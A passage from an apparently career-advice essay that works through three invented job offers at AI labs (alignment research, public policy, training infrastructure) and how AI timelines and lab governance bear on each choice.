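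Nobody knows which row is right. Nanda refuses to give a forecast in public and thinks the field should prepare for both short and long timelines. The field can do this by assigning different people to each, but a job seeker has to choose one. In July 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that AI had improved faster that year than the author expected. Someone who shares this view should give little weight to what a job will teach her and much more to what she would do in her first year.

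### An alignment researcher who may publish

Three invented offers illustrate the steps. In the first, a lab wants Priya to develop ways to detect deception inside models. She may publish anything unless the lab objects in writing within 30 days, on grounds of security or trade secrets. Her future team once delayed a release by three weeks, and a product engineer who had to fix the model confirms this. The lab can lend her to other teams for at most six weeks a year. Her alternative is a non-profit that does similar research on open models for half the pay.

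The role, the team and the terms all look good, so the decision depends on how the lab compares with the non-profit. Suppose her method already works on small models. If she expects dangerous systems within two years, she should probably join the lab, because she needs to test the method on the newest models soon and might spend months negotiating access from outside. If she expects them in ten years, the non-profit looks better, because she could improve the method there, publish freely and ask a lab to test it later.

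Two researchers with the same values and opinion of the lab could therefore choose differently if they disagree about how much time is left, though Rogero would tell both to refuse the offer.

### A public policy manager

Daniel's offer comes from a lab that says it wants a strong federal safety law. The lab shows him its published positions and names a state bill that it supported on its policy staff's advice, even though the bill raised the lab's costs. But he would have to argue for whatever bill the executives chose, and he couldn't discuss a draft with anyone outside the lab. A think tank that advises some of the same congressional offices has also offered him a job.

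Daniel could ask the lab's head of policy about Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026. If Daniel had thought a draft like that was too weak, what could he have done before it leaked? A good answer would be that he could have taken his objection to the executives and declined to present the bill. If he could only have suggested better ways to explain it, he should be wary.

Whether a job seeker should accept the lab's offer depends on what he thinks changes executives' minds. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to speak up against the draft and thought they would probably persuade the policy team if they kept up the pressure. If the job seeker agrees, he might take the lab job, because he could object before the company settled on a position. He would choose the think tank if he thinks Anthropic began its rewrite only because outsiders attacked the leaked text, since he could publicly criticize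 the next draft from there.

The evidence favours the think tank. Anthropic promised changes after public criticism, but there is no public example of an employee stopping a weak draft before it went out. A written right to refuse a particular bill would make the lab's offer much better.

### An engineer on "safety-relevant" training infrastructure

A lab offers Lena a job making large training runs crash less often and use chips more efficiently. The advert describes the work as safety-relevant because the alignment team uses the same computers. She asks what share of the computing power goes to alignment research, and the manager says about 5%. Her work would therefore save about 19 hours of computing for everything else for each hour it saves for alignment. This is a capabilities job, and anyone who follows 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb against work that mainly speeds up AI would rule it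 out without considering anything else.

Some reasonable people would still accept. One anonymous expert points out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would have increased their number by only 1/6,000. The expert thinks that what this person learns and their later influence on safety could easily matter more. Another expert says that a few very talented engineers account for a large part of progress. If so, someone a very selective lab wants to hire could have a much larger effect than the average researcher.

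Lena's decision depends on how much she thinks one good engineer speeds up a lab, and on whether she expects to have enough time to use what she learns. The case for refusing is stronger, because the harm would begin in her first month, while the benefit depends on a second job she may never take.

Lena could also ask whether the lab has an engineering team that supports its safety researchers, and whether she could join that instead. DeepMind has a small one that works only on speeding up safety experiments, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a good engineer could have a large impact there without knowing much about machine learning. If the lab wants her only for the large training runs, she should turn down the offer.
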